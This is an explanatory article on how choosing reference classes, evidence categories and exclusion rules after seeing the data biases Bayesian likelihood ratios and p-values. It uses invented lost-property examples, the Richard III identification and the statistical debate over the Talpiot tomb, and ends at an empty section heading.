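# Post hoc choice of reference class and exclusion rules as a source of bias in Bayesian evidence assessment

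## What are reference classes, exclusion rules and posterior odds?

Bayesian evidence assessment quantifies how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. The analyst starts with the odds on the hypothesis before considering the evidence, then multiplies them by how many times more probable each finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Forensic scientists use this method to assess whether a suspect left a trace at a crime scene. *Use of prior odds for missing persons identifications* (Budowle, Ge and colleagues, 2011) describes how specialists use it to identify human remains after mass disasters.

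Before multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratios to get posterior odds, an analyst has to decide which population to compare the case with, which findings count as evidence for the hypothesis, which to set aside as uninformative, and which would rule the hypothesis out. Probability theory does not determine these choices. An analyst who makes them after seeing the evidence can push the result towards a favoured answer, even while acting sincerely. The bias is hard to spot because each choice usually looks reasonable on its own.

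To see how reference classes, exclusion rules and posterior odds are related, suppose the lost-property office at a railway station holds 21 wallets with no name in them. Helen Marsh has reported hers missing, and the staff are sure it is one of the 21. A clerk opens one at random and finds a membership card for a climbing gym, a stamp card from a coffee shop, a pharmacy receipt and a photograph of two children. The question is whether this wallet is Helen's.

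### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before the clerk looks inside, the chance that this wallet is Helen's is 1/21 and the chance that it is not is 20/21, so the prior odds are 1 to 20. The probability of a hypothesis equals its odds divided by one plus its odds.

Next comes the gym card. Helen belongs to that gym and says that she has the card on her about four days in five, so the probability of finding it in her wallet is 0.8. Suppose that 2% of the other travellers carry one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false: 0.8/0.02, or 40. Bayes' theorem then takes a very short form:

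posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here that gives 1/20 × 40 = 2. The posterior odds, meaning the odds after the clerk has taken the card into account, are 2 to 1 that the wallet is Helen's, a probability of two thirds.

The rule follows from the ordinary version of Bayes' theorem, in which the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence equals the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, times the prior probability of the hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. When the equation for "Helen's" is divided by the equation for "not Helen's", the overall probability of the evidence cancels. Orloff and Bloom (2022) point out in *Bayesian Updating*, their notes for a course at MIT, that this conveniently removes the need to compute it.

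A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds of a hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the final probability of the hypothesis. Orloff and Bloom give the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease that affects about one person in 15,000. By their rough figures, certain eye problems are ten times as common in people with the disease as in others. The eye problems are therefore strong evidence of the disease, but someone who has them still has less than one chance in a thousand of having it, because the prior odds are so low.

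Each further finding multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. If Helen carries the coffee-shop card half the time and a tenth of other travellers carry one, the card's likelihood ratio is 5, and the odds of 2 to 1 become 10 to 1. This multiplication is valid only if the findings are conditionally independent, which means that the two cards turn up together as often as chance would predict, both in strangers' wallets and in Helen's. If the coffee shop is in the lobby of the gym, climbers will tend to carry both cards, and a ratio of 5 is too high.

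Orloff and Bloom use "Bayes factor" as another name for the likelihood ratio. Many statisticians reserve the term for cases where each hypothesis is a statistical model with unknown quantities, and the analyst averages the likelihood over a prior distribution for them. Suppose Helen cannot say how often she carries the gym card, and the clerk considers every rate from 60% to 100% equally plausible. The clerk then uses the average, 80%, as the numerator of the ratio.

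The same arithmetic was used to identify a skeleton that archaeologists dug up in Leicester in 2012, at the presumed site of the friary where Richard III of England was buried in 1485. *Identification of the remains of King Richard III* (King, Gonzalez Fortes and colleagues, 2014) starts from a deliberately sceptical prior probability of 0.025, which is odds of 1 to 39. A cautious reading of the DNA gave a likelihood ratio of 79, so the posterior odds were about 2 to 1, much like those for the wallet after the gym card. The non-genetic evidence (age, sex, a curved spine, battle wounds, radiocarbon date) had a likelihood ratio of 85,000. Multiplying the two ratios gives 6.7 million, which is so large that the sceptical prior hardly matters.

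### What a p-value is

Many published analyses report a p-value instead of posterior odds. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is the explanation that a test tries to cast doubt on, usually that there is no effect or no connection. In the wallet example, the null hypothesis is that the owner is some other traveller.

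Suppose the clerk's test has only two outcomes, gym card or no gym card. Of strangers' wallets, 2% contain the card, so finding it gives p = 0.02, which is below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result statistically significant. This p-value is the probability of finding the card if the wallet belongs to a stranger. Once the card has been found, the probability that the wallet belongs to a stranger is one in three, as calculated above, not 2%. The p-value also doesn't take prior odds into account. If the wallet had come from a city depot with 2,001 nameless wallets, p would still be 0.02, but the posterior odds that it was Helen's would drop to 1 to 50.

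The American Statistical Association thought the confusion common enough to issue formal guidance. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) explains that a p-value describes data in relation to a hypothetical explanation, not the explanation itself. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of the decade of argument that followed, describes an imaginary trial of a reading app with p = 0.034. If the app did nothing, about 3 in 100 such trials would show a difference at least that large. This does not mean the app has a 97% chance of working. Patra and Jha add that even the correct reading holds only if the study followed its plan.

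### Four decisions that come before the arithmetic

The wallet calculation assumed several things, starting with the reference class, which is the population the analyst compares a case with to give it a probability. The choice of class affects both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio. The prior odds of 1 to 20 came from treating the 21 wallets in the office as the class. The 2% in the likelihood ratio is also a share of some group, and it would be different for all rail travellers, users of this one station and people who live near the gym.

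The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) includes an example that shows how much the choice of reference class can matter. An American picked at random at the start of 2000 had a 0.87% chance of dying that year, while one picked from those aged 75 or over had an 8.2% chance. An eighty-year-old belongs to both groups, and philosophers have long argued over whether one of them is the correct reference class.

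The bottom half of the likelihood ratio is in fact an average over everybody else who might own the wallet:

P(card | not Helen's) = w₁ × P(card | owner 1) + w₂ × P(card | owner 2) + …

The weights w add up to 1, and each is the analyst's probability that that person is the owner if Helen is not. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) defines the relevant population as everyone whose prior probability is above zero. The theory allows equal weights but doesn't require them, so two careful analysts can get different likelihood ratios from the same card.

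The choice of reference class can even change which hypothesis the evidence supports. Orloff and Bloom describe a crime scene with two blood traces, one of type O and one of the rare type AB, and a suspect, Oliver, with type O. If 60% of the local population has type O, the likelihood ratio for Oliver's presence is 0.83, which is weak evidence that he was not there. At 50% the ratio is exactly 1, and below 50% the same blood is evidence that he was there. The UK Forensic Science Regulator's *Allele frequency databases and reporting guidance* requires experts to name the population group they used and give reasons for selecting it if the likelihood ratio depends on that choice.

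Brümmer and de Villiers (2014), in *What is the 'relevant population' in Bayesian forensic inference?*, show that the numerator and denominator of the ratio must rest on the same background assumptions. The ratio is meaningless if the prosecution supplies the assumptions for the numerator and the defence supplies those for the denominator. For example, the clerk cannot calculate Helen's 80% for a weekday, when she climbs, and the strangers' 2% for a Sunday.

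The second decision is the list of relevant categories, the kinds of finding that the analyst counts as evidence for the hypothesis. The list determines which likelihood ratios are multiplied together and how broad each category is. For example, "a card for this gym" and "a card for any sports club" have different probabilities, both for Helen and for strangers. In a p-value, the list determines which results count as "at least as extreme" as the observed one. The clerk needs it to decide whether a wallet with the coffee card but no gym card is as extreme as the one on the counter.

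The analyst puts every finding that isn't on the list into an "other" category and treats it as uninformative, usually by giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. The pharmacy receipt probably belongs there, since Helen is about as likely as anyone to have one. But Helen has no children, so her wallet is less likely than a stranger's to contain a photograph of two children, perhaps a quarter as likely. Putting the photograph in "other" replaces that ratio of 1/4 with 1, which discards evidence that the wallet isn't hers.

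Finally, the disqualifying rule specifies which findings would rule the hypothesis out. Such a finding makes the numerator of the likelihood ratio zero, so the posterior odds are also zero and no later evidence can raise them. Sometimes this follows from logic: if someone rolls a 7 with a hidden die, the die cannot have six sides. Brümmer and de Villiers note that reference classes can have the same effect. If the suspect and the perpetrator come from populations with no member in common, they are different people, and there is no need to analyse the trace.

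More often the zero is a judgement. The Leicester skeleton's Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, did not match those of living men recorded as descendants of Richard's male-line relatives. A strict exclusion rule would have ruled out Richard on that basis. King and colleagues instead estimated a 16% chance that the recorded father was not the real one at least once in the 19 generations, across both branches of the family tree, between Richard and the men's common ancestor. They therefore counted the mismatch as modest evidence against the identification, which lowered their genetic likelihood ratio from 478 to 79, a factor of about six. Their treatment looks right, because it rests on an estimated rate of false paternity and they reported both figures. But an analyst could have multiplied the likelihood ratio by zero, a sixth or one for the same finding and defended the choice,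 at least to a casual reader.

Exclusion rules leave observations, cases or studies out of an analysis, which alters the counts used to calculate the probabilities. Feuerverger (2008) had to make all of these decisions together in *Statistical analysis of an archeological find*, which asks whether a tomb in Jerusalem had belonged to the family of Jesus of Nazareth. Feuerverger took name frequencies from a lexicon of ancient Jewish names, after excluding the fictitious people in it. The study also lists people one might expect in such a tomb and people whose presence would disqualify it, and it assigns a value of 1 to an "Other" category.

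### Post hoc, arbitrary and dishonest choices

Critics of an analysis often conflate three complaints. One is that a choice is arbitrary, meaning that other options would have served as well and no reason favours the one taken. The 0.05 threshold is arbitrary, and Patra and Jha call it "a choice, not a law of nature". But if a researcher sets the threshold before collecting any data, the results cannot influence that choice.

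A post hoc choice is one that the analyst makes after seeing data that could influence it. Such a choice need not be arbitrary. After seeing the photograph, the clerk may call it "other" because plenty of childless people carry a picture of a niece and nephew. That is a decent reason, but the clerk looked for one only because the photograph was there. If it had shown a climbing wall, the same clerk might well have added it to the list of relevant categories.

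Dishonesty depends on what the analyst knows and hides. A clerk who hides the photograph in a drawer is dishonest, and so is an expert who picks a flattering comparison population before any test has taken place, even though that choice is not post hoc. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish post hoc choice from dishonesty. They believe that most researchers who shape an analysis around their data run only one analysis and think it the natural one. Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, worries that talk of cheating smears honest people who have made a statistical mistake, and lets other honest people assume that their results must be sound because they did not cheat.

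The timing of even a sensible, honest choice matters because the properties claimed for a statistical result, such as its error rate, depend on what the analyst would have done with every data set that might have turned up. The figure of 0.02 is correct for a clerk who decided in advance to look only for the gym card. It is wrong for a clerk who opens the wallet first and counts whatever happens to fit Helen. If ten of her habits could each leave a trace, and each trace turns up independently in 2% of strangers' wallets, then about 18% of strangers' wallets will contain at least one. The clerk may run only one test on each of those wallets and honestly report p = 0.02 every time, but because the contents determine which test is run, the procedure's error rate is about 18%.

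Exclusion rules can also depend on the sample. Rubin (2017) describes a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire because, in this sample, it lowers a standard measure of how closely answers to the questions correlate. In another sample from the same population, the question would have passed this check and the researcher would have kept it.

Posterior odds carry a different guarantee, which is that Bayesian probabilities are consistent given the model and the prior. Patra and Jha say these probabilities are only as good as those inputs. How much protection the guarantee offers is disputed, but forensic practice does not rely on it. The International Society for Forensic Genetics (ISFG) advises that the hypotheses an expert compares must not be "findings-led". Ideally, the expert sets them from the case information before the results of the DNA comparison are known.

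Brümmer and de Villiers appear to say the opposite, since they conclude that the forensic evidence should help to determine the relevant population. In their example, though, the parties agree beforehand how any recording they might hear will affect which population each speaker probably belongs to, whereas the clerk with the photograph had agreed to nothing beforehand. Someone steals a device that teaches foreigners the local language, and everyone agrees that the thief is a non-native speaker. The thief's voice is on the device, and the suspect, a man, will not say whether he is a native speaker. Before anyone analyses the recordings, the parties assign a probability of one half to the suspect's being non-native and one half to the thief's being male. They then use the recordings to update both probabilities through Bayes' theorem, with speech models that they have also agreed on in advance.

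## How does each choice move the result?

An invented case with round numbers makes it easy to see how large each effect can be. The lost-property office now holds 11 suitcases without labels, one of which is Helen Marsh's. The hypothesis H is that the case on the counter is hers, so the prior odds on H are 1 to 10. The clerk will take out four items and sort each into one of four categories, which between them cover everything that travellers pack. The clerk also knows how often an item of each kind turns up in Helen's luggage and in other people's:

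| Category | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: climbing gear | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| B: other sports kit | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| C: office clothes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| D: children's things | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Helen has no children, but she buys presents for a niece, so D has a small probability for her rather than zero.

The four items taken out are a harness (A), a chalk bag (A), an office shirt (C) and a toy (D). If they are independent, the likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 0.67 × 0.25 = 2.67, which gives posterior odds of 0.267, a probability of 21%. The climbing gear favours Helen and the shirt and toy count against her, so the four items together favour her only weakly.

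### The same four items under other rules

Suppose the clerk now decides that the shirt and the toy are irrelevant because anyone might pack them, and moves both to the "other" category, with a likelihood ratio of 1. The overall ratio rises to 16 and the probability that the case is Helen's rises to 62%, although the contents of the case haven't changed. Assigning a ratio of 1 amounts to claiming that Helen packs such things as often as other travellers do, but by the clerk's own figures they make up 30% of her luggage and 70% of everyone else's.

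An "other" category does no harm if it keeps its own probabilities. A clerk who doesn't want to separate office clothes from children's things can pool C and D into one category, with a probability of 0.3 if H is true and 0.7 if it is false. Each item in it then has a ratio of 0.43, the overall ratio is 2.94, and the posterior probability is 23%. Pooling loses detail, because a toy is stronger evidence against Helen than a shirt. The loss would be larger with two toys in place of the shirt and the toy, since the pair would get a ratio of 0.18 instead of 0.06.

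The same holds for DNA. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) considers two people who may be siblings. An expert can compare their full profiles or just count the gene variants they share, and either method gives a legitimate likelihood ratio for the information it uses. If the parents' profiles later showed that the two cannot be siblings, that would still be "absolutely no reason to dismiss" the ratio calculated without those profiles.

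A stricter clerk might reason that a childless woman has no toys and treat D as disqualifying. The posterior probability that the case is Helen's is then zero, whatever the other three items are. If the clerk instead put the probability of a child's item in Helen's luggage at 1 in 100, the same four items would give a 2.6% chance that the case was hers, and a few more pieces of climbing gear could still reverse the verdict.

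The clerk gets the highest result by also splitting a category. The clerk notices that one of the climbing items is a chalk bag and chalk bags make up only 2% of the items in strangers' luggage. The clerk then divides Helen's probability for climbing gear, 0.4, by 0.02 and gets a ratio of 20. With the harness still at 4 and the shirt and toy still neutral, the overall ratio is 80 and the posterior probability is 89%.

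The clerk has mistakenly used 0.4, the probability of climbing gear of any kind, both for chalk bags and for all other climbing gear. The probabilities for Helen's luggage therefore add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.4, but probabilities for categories that do not overlap cannot add up to more than one. If chalk bags make up a fifth of Helen's climbing gear, as they do of other people's, their probability is 0.08 for her and 0.02 for strangers, and the ratio is 4, as it was before the split.

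Helen may be unusually fond of chalk bags, but the clerk must then take any probability he adds to them from the rest of her climbing gear, including harnesses. The most favourable division for these two items is 0.2 each, which gives a combined ratio of 10 × 2.5 = 25, compared with 16 without the split and 80 with the clerk's mistake. If chalk bags took up the whole 0.4, Helen would own no harness, and the harness would rule her out.

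A wider reference class, such as 101 suitcases at a city depot, lowers the prior odds to 1 to 100. The result under the clerk's neutral rule then falls from 62% to 14%, and the result of the full calculation falls from 21% to 2.6%. A careful clerk would also redo the column for strangers, because the depot's customers may pack differently. If climbing gear were half as common among them, each piece would have a ratio of 8, and the neutral rule would give 39%.

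### A test that every likelihood ratio must pass

There is a simple way to catch the neutral rule and the faulty split without arguing about shirts or chalk bags. Take the likelihood ratio for each category and average the ratios over items from strangers' luggage, weighting each category by how often strangers' items fall into it:

0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1

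The answer is 1 for any choice of probabilities. Each ratio has the strangers' probability as its denominator, and weighting multiplies the ratio by that same probability, so the two cancel. This leaves the column for Helen, whose entries must add up to 1.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) prove the same result for continuous data in *E-values as statistical evidence* and explain it as a bet. A gambler pays one dollar for a ticket that pays out the likelihood ratio in dollars. If H is false, the ticket returns one dollar on average, so the gambler cannot expect a profit. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the assumption that H is false.

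Under the neutral rule, C and D pay a full dollar each, and the average becomes 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.4. The gambler can expect to make 40 cents on every item even though the case belongs to a stranger. Averages of independent items multiply, so for four items the figure is 1.4⁴, or 3.84. The other rules give these results:

| Rule | Likelihood ratio for the four items | Posterior probability from odds of 1 to 10 | Average ratio per item if H is false |
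|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 2.67 | 21% | 1 |
| Pool C and D | 2.94 | 23% | 1 |
| Treat C and D as neutral | 16 | 62% | 1.4 |
| Treat C and D as neutral and split off chalk bags | 80 | 89% | 1.72 |
| Make D disqualifying | 0 | 0% | 0.9 |

An average below 1 is an error in the other direction. The clerk who made D disqualifying took a probability of 0.1 away from children's things without reassigning it. If Helen never packs them, her other luggage must account for that 0.1, so the ratios for A, B and C should all rise by a ninth.

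Under the neutral rule, the error grows with the amount of evidence, because no item can lower the odds. If the clerk removes twenty items from a stranger's case and they fall in the expected proportions (two of A, four of B, six of C and eight of D), the neutral rule gives a likelihood ratio of 81 and a probability of 89% that the case is Helen's. The correct ratio is about 1 to 9,200 against her. Chugg and colleagues show that a valid ratio could not mislead so regularly, because when H is false, its chance of reaching any given value is at most one divided by that value. If it reached 81 more often than once in 81 cases, those cases alone would push its average above the limit of 1.

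Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* makes the same point about probabilities. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the expected posterior probability must equal the prior. The essay uses an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a good life, since witches try to appear virtuous. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. The neutral rule is a milder version of this reasoning. The prior probability that the case is Helen's is 9.1%, but a clerk who plans to use the neutral rule on a single item has an expected posterior of 12.4%. If the clerk could justify that rise before opening the case, the prior should already have been higher.

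A ratio can pass the test and still be wrong. Suppose the clerk treats office clothes as neutral and children's things as disqualifying. The average is then 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = 1. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that a score that is never negative and averages exactly 1 under the null hypothesis is a likelihood ratio for some alternative hypothesis. Here the alternative is a traveller whose luggage is 30% office clothes and who never packs children's things, which does not describe Helen. The neutral rule is worse, because its average of 1.4 means that it is not a likelihood ratio for any traveller.

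Forensic laboratories run checks like this on the software that calculates likelihood ratios for DNA traces. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* describes tests that compare a trace with people known not to have contributed to it. Ratios above 1,000, for instance, should occur in no more than one in 1,000 such comparisons. A stricter check, called calibration, tests whether ratios of every size occur as often as they should. Both checks become impractical for very large ratios because they need too many samples.

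Averages from computer simulations have a related weakness. In *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors*, Okada (2026) traces it to rare but enormous values. Even with four items from a suitcase, more than half of the average of 1 comes from the 5% of strangers' suitcases that yield two or more pieces of climbing gear. A short simulation can easily include so few of these suitcases that a correct calculation looks wrong.

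### Why a rule fixed in advance rescues a p-value but not a posterior

Feuerverger used a version of the neutral rule to score the names in a Jerusalem tomb. His score gave credit for names that fitted a particular family and assigned the neutral value of 1 to all the others. Fuchs (2008), in *Discussion of: Statistical analysis of an archeological find*, objected that rules which reward expected names and never penalise unexpected ones are likely to favour the hypothesis. Feuerverger (2008), in *Rejoinder of: Statistical analysis of an archeological find*, replied that this was not entirely correct. If the analyst specifies the score without reference to the data and correctly calculates its distribution under the null hypothesis, the test has its stated error rate, and only its power, the probability of detecting the hypothesis when it is true, is in question.

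Feuerverger is right about p-values. Chugg and colleagues define a p-value as any number calculated from the data that, if the null hypothesis is true, falls at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, at or below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, and so on. An analyst can build one from any score by working out how often a score at least as extreme would occur if the null hypothesis were true. The score does not have to be a likelihood ratio, or even a sensible measure of evidence.

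The clerk can therefore keep the neutral rule and treat its 16 only as a score. A case scores 16 or more only if at least two of its four items are climbing gear, since one piece of climbing gear and three pieces of other sports kit score only 13.5. Of strangers' cases, 5.2% score 16 or more, so p = 0.052. The neutral rule inflates the score of the case on the counter, but it inflates the scores of strangers' cases in the same way, so comparing them cancels the advantage.

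A clerk who flags every case that scores 16 or more will flag 52% of the cases that really are Helen's. Flagging every case with a full likelihood ratio of 5 or more raises the detection rate to 61%, with a slightly lower false alarm rate of 4.8%, because the full ratio also uses the shirts and toys. *Statistical analysis of an archeological find* accepts "some modest losses of power" of this sort, and calls the sacrifice "partial payment toward any inadvertent post hoc indebtedness". But if the analyst chose the rule after seeing the data, the stated error rate no longer holds, and using a less powerful test does not restore it.

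For the four items on the counter, the full ratio gives p = 0.084, a weaker result than the neutral rule's 0.052. Either figure is sound if the clerk committed to that score beforehand. Calculating both and reporting the smaller one raises the error rate.

Fuchs is right about posterior probabilities. Suppose the clerk writes down the neutral rule, has it witnessed, and repeats the exercise 11,000 times, with Helen's case on the counter in 1,000 of them. A score of exactly 16 will turn up about 86 times with Helen's case and 294 times with a stranger's. The case is therefore hers in 86 of the 380 times the score is 16, or 23%, but the clerk announces a probability of 62% each time. Committing to the rule in advance doesn't help, because the clerk still puts the wrong number into Bayes' theorem. A score of 16 is only 2.94 times as common with Helen's case as with a stranger's, the same ratio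 that pooling gave.

A p-value depends only on how the case ranks among the cases that the null hypothesis would produce, so it would stay at 0.052 if the clerk squared every score. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the score itself, so squaring a score of 16 to get 256 would raise the posterior probability from 62% to 96%.

### Splitting a category until the p-value falls

Splitting a category can change a p-value even when the analyst's arithmetic is correct. Höfling and Wasserman show this in their 2008 comment on Feuerverger's analysis, with a short example given here with names in place of their letters. In a population, a third of the people are named Anna, a third Beth and a third Clara. A third of the Annas use a rare spelling and the rest use a common one. The family of interest has one Anna and one Beth, and either spelling would fit its Anna. A tomb contains a single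 inscription, an Anna in the rare spelling.

Under Feuerverger's method, the score of a relevant name is its frequency, and a lower score is more surprising. If the analyst ignores spelling, Anna and Beth both score 1/3. Two thirds of the population have a name that scores this low, so p = 2/3. If the analyst separates the spellings, the rare Anna scores 1/9, the common Anna 2/9 and Beth 1/3. The inscription has the rare spelling, and only one person in nine has a name that scores as low, so p = 1/9. Separating the spellings therefore cuts the p-value to a sixth, although both spellings were equally acceptable.

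Höfling and Wasserman print a score of 0 for the irrelevant name, Clara, which must be an error. Lower scores mean more surprising finds, so a 0 would make Clara the most surprising, and the two p-values would be 1 and 4/9. The published values of 2/3 and 1/9 require Clara to score 1, the value Feuerverger's convention assigns to "Other".

In reply, Feuerverger says that a spelling does not count merely because it is rare. It must be relevant to the person and appear on a list, drawn up beforehand, of increasingly specific forms of the name. The analyst may use every known spelling to draw up the list, including those from the tomb, as long as the process ignores which ones came from there. Feuerverger also points out that the method Höfling and Wasserman prefer, which lumps all forms of a name together, would give no extra weight to an inscription that read "Yeshua of Nazareth, son of Yehosef".

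The reply deals with the error rate. If the list came first, 1/9 is a correct p-value, because a random member of the population has the rare spelling one time in nine. But the example already assumes that both spellings are relevant, so a rule against irrelevant spellings does not explain why the evidence looks so much stronger after the split.

Kadane (2008), in *Discussion of: Bayesian views of an archaeological find*, argues that the problem is the score itself, which has no theory behind it, and asks, "What have you got when you're done?" Kadane wants the probability of the inscription under both hypotheses. Suppose an inscription from the family's tomb is equally likely to name its Anna or its Beth. Ignoring spelling, the likelihood ratio for an Anna is 1/2 divided by 1/3, or 1.5. If the family's Anna was no more likely than any other to use the rare spelling, the ratio for that spelling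 is 1/6 divided by 1/9, which is also 1.5. Splitting the name by spelling has cut the p-value to a sixth without changing the strength of the evidence. If documents showed that she always used the rare spelling, the ratio for that spelling would be 4.5, and an Anna in the common spelling could not have been her.

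## What happened when a Jerusalem tomb was analysed after its names were known?

Feuerverger devised his score for a tomb in East Talpiot, a suburb of Jerusalem. A construction company uncovered the tomb in March 1980 while blasting at an apartment site. It held ten ossuaries, limestone boxes in which first-century Jewish families placed the bones of relatives about a year after death. Six of the ossuaries had inscriptions. One inscription, in Greek, seemed to read Mariamenou [η] Mara, where the bracketed letter stands for a short stroke between the words. The other five were in Hebrew letters: Marya (a form of Mary), Yoseh (a short form of Joseph), Matya (a short form of Matthew), Yeshua bar Yehosef (Jesus son of Joseph) and Yehuda bar Yeshua (Judah son of Jesus).

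Robbers had entered the tomb in antiquity. Nobody recorded which niche each ossuary came from, and the bones were reburied without proper study, so the names were the main evidence left.

In 2007 the Discovery Channel broadcast *The Lost Tomb of Jesus*, a documentary arguing that this was the family tomb of Jesus of Nazareth. An editorial, *Statistics and "The lost tomb of Jesus"* (2008), quotes the film's best-known number, 1 in 600, as the odds "that all six names would appear together in one tomb". According to Fuchs, the film's narrator gave it as the chance that the tomb is not the family's, if the Greek name is Mary Magdalene's. These claims differ in the same way that a p-value differs from a posterior probability.

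Feuerverger calculated the number. In *Q&A With the Statistician Who Calculated the Odds*, he told Mims that the film-makers' request had surprised him. He stood by the figure, but only with the caveat that it depended on "assumptions that I was asked to use". Scientific American's *Has James Cameron Found Jesus's Tomb* quotes Tal Ilan, who compiled the main lexicon of ancient Jewish names and firmly rejects the identification. She said the names "are in every tomb in Jerusalem", though she allowed that this exact combination might be unusual.

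Feuerverger's full analysis appeared in 2008, with critical comments from other statisticians. It lists nine assumptions, and a footnote credits seven of them to Simcha Jacobovici, the film-maker behind the documentary.

### How the inscriptions became one number

The null hypothesis in *Statistical analysis of an archeological find* is that the names in the tomb are random draws from the names in use at the time. The rival hypothesis is that the tomb belonged to the family of Jesus. A likelihood ratio requires the probability of every possible set of names in that family's tomb, which Feuerverger did not want to specify. He instead used a score, the "relevance and rareness" value, which is lower for more surprising finds.

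Feuerverger began by listing the people one might expect to find in a tomb of Jesus's family. When Jesus died, in about 30 CE, a follower supplied his tomb, so the family seems not to have had one yet. Jews in Jerusalem stopped using ossuaries in 70 CE. Limiting the list to people who died between those dates excludes Jesus's father, Joseph, who had died earlier, and his brothers Simon and Judah, who probably lived past 70 CE. The remaining men are Jesus and his brothers James and Joses. The women are his mother Mary, two possible sisters called Mariam and Salome, and Mary Magdalene, a follower who was present at his burial. Feuerverger considered Martha, Joanna and Cleopas remote possibilities and left them out of the baseline calculation.

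Each candidate was then assigned nested sets of name forms, from rare to common. For Joses, the inner set contained Yoseh and its equivalents, and the outer set contained every form of Joseph. For Jesus's mother, the inner set was Marya and the outer set was every form of Mary. For Mary Magdalene, the innermost set contained only Mariamenou [η] Mara. A name found in the tomb took the value of the smallest set it belonged to.

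That value is usually the set's frequency in Ilan's lexicon, which lists 2,509 real men and 317 real women. For example, the lexicon has 221 Josephs, or 8.8% of the men. Of the 46 whose names come from ossuaries, 7 have a form like Yoseh. Multiplying 8.8% by 7/46 gives 1.3%. The same steps, applied to the 44 Marys on ossuaries, give the values for the two women:

| Name in the tomb | How Feuerverger scored it | Value |
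|---|---|---|
| Mariamenou [η] Mara | Rarest form for Mary Magdalene (1 of 44 Marys) | 0.0053 |
| Marya | Rarer form for Jesus's mother (13 of 44 Marys) | 0.069 |
| Yoseh | Rarer form for the brother Joses (7 of 46 Josephs) | 0.0134 |
| Yeshua, son of Yehosef | Jesus | 0.0403 |
| Yehosef, the father | Joseph | 0.0881 |
| Matya | "Other" | 1 |
| Yehuda bar Yeshua | Set aside | none |

The product of these values is 1.74 × 10⁻⁸. Fourteen further rules adjust it for family relationships. For instance, if the father in a father-and-son inscription is "other", the son's name gets no credit. If the son isn't mentioned in the New Testament but has a name that runs in the family, his value is multiplied by 5. A bonus for the pairing "Jesus son of Joseph" divides the product by 1.2, which brings the tomb's final value to 1.45 × 10⁻⁸.

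Mortera and Vicard (2008), in another published comment, call the factors of 5 and 1.2 arbitrary. They also object that Feuerverger treats the name frequencies as known, although these are estimates from a sample that is probably not random. This objection is strongest for Mariamenou [η] Mara, whose frequency is based on a single inscription, the one in the tomb.

Feuerverger also described a disqualifying rule. The tomb would be ruled out if it held the father Joseph, Simon or Judah, though other people might have borne the same names. Many names foreign to the family, which he did not specify, would also rule it out. He did not implement this list, and argued that leaving it out was conservative because the tomb contained no disqualifying name, so applying the list would only remove some of the random samples that match or beat the tomb. That is true only if Matya and Yehuda bar Yeshua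 are not disqualifying, which he had decided when he already knew both names were in the tomb.

### From 1.45 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 in 1,655

To find how often chance would produce a score this low, Feuerverger used a computer to go through every way of filling such a tomb with two women, two single men and a father and son from the lexicon. There are 3.98 × 10¹⁸ ways, or 3.61 × 10¹⁸ after removing unrealistic ones, such as those in which the same man dies twice. In 1.98 × 10¹² of these, the score is at least as low as the tomb's. He calls this proportion, one in 1,821,000, the tail area. It is about 38 times as large as the score, because many other combinations of names would have been just as surprising.

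But people noticed this tomb because of its names, so the calculation must allow for all the other tombs they might have noticed instead. Feuerverger estimated the number of such tombs from earlier work by Fuchs, later one of his critics, who had put the number of men buried in inscribed ossuaries around Jerusalem at about 4,370. Feuerverger assumed half as many women, which gave enough people for about 1,100 tombs like this one. Multiplying the tail area by 1,100 gives 1 in 1,655, or p = 0.0006.

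The 1,100 tombs are one possible reference class. Counting only the roughly 100 tombs that he took to be already explored gives a result of about 1 in 18,000. Counting 10,000 tombs, enough for the city's whole adult Jewish population over the period, gives 1 in 182. All these figures are small, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which of these tomb counts is used.

Feuerverger also converted his result into posterior odds. The prior odds for any one of the 1,100 tombs are 1 to 1,099. The likelihood ratio is θ, the probability that the family's own tomb would score at least as low as this one, divided by the tail area. The posterior odds are 1,657 to 1 if θ is 1, and more than 160 to 1 if θ is 0.1.

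θ cannot be determined from the name frequencies. For the family's real tomb to score so low, several of the listed people would have to be in it, and the family would have to have inscribed the rare forms of their names. Feuerverger concedes in his rejoinder that the family might have used only common forms. If θ were 1 in 1,000, the posterior odds would be less than 2 to 1. He derives a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.049 for θ, but from a single observation, the tomb that prompted the question.

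### Four inscriptions that could have been scored differently

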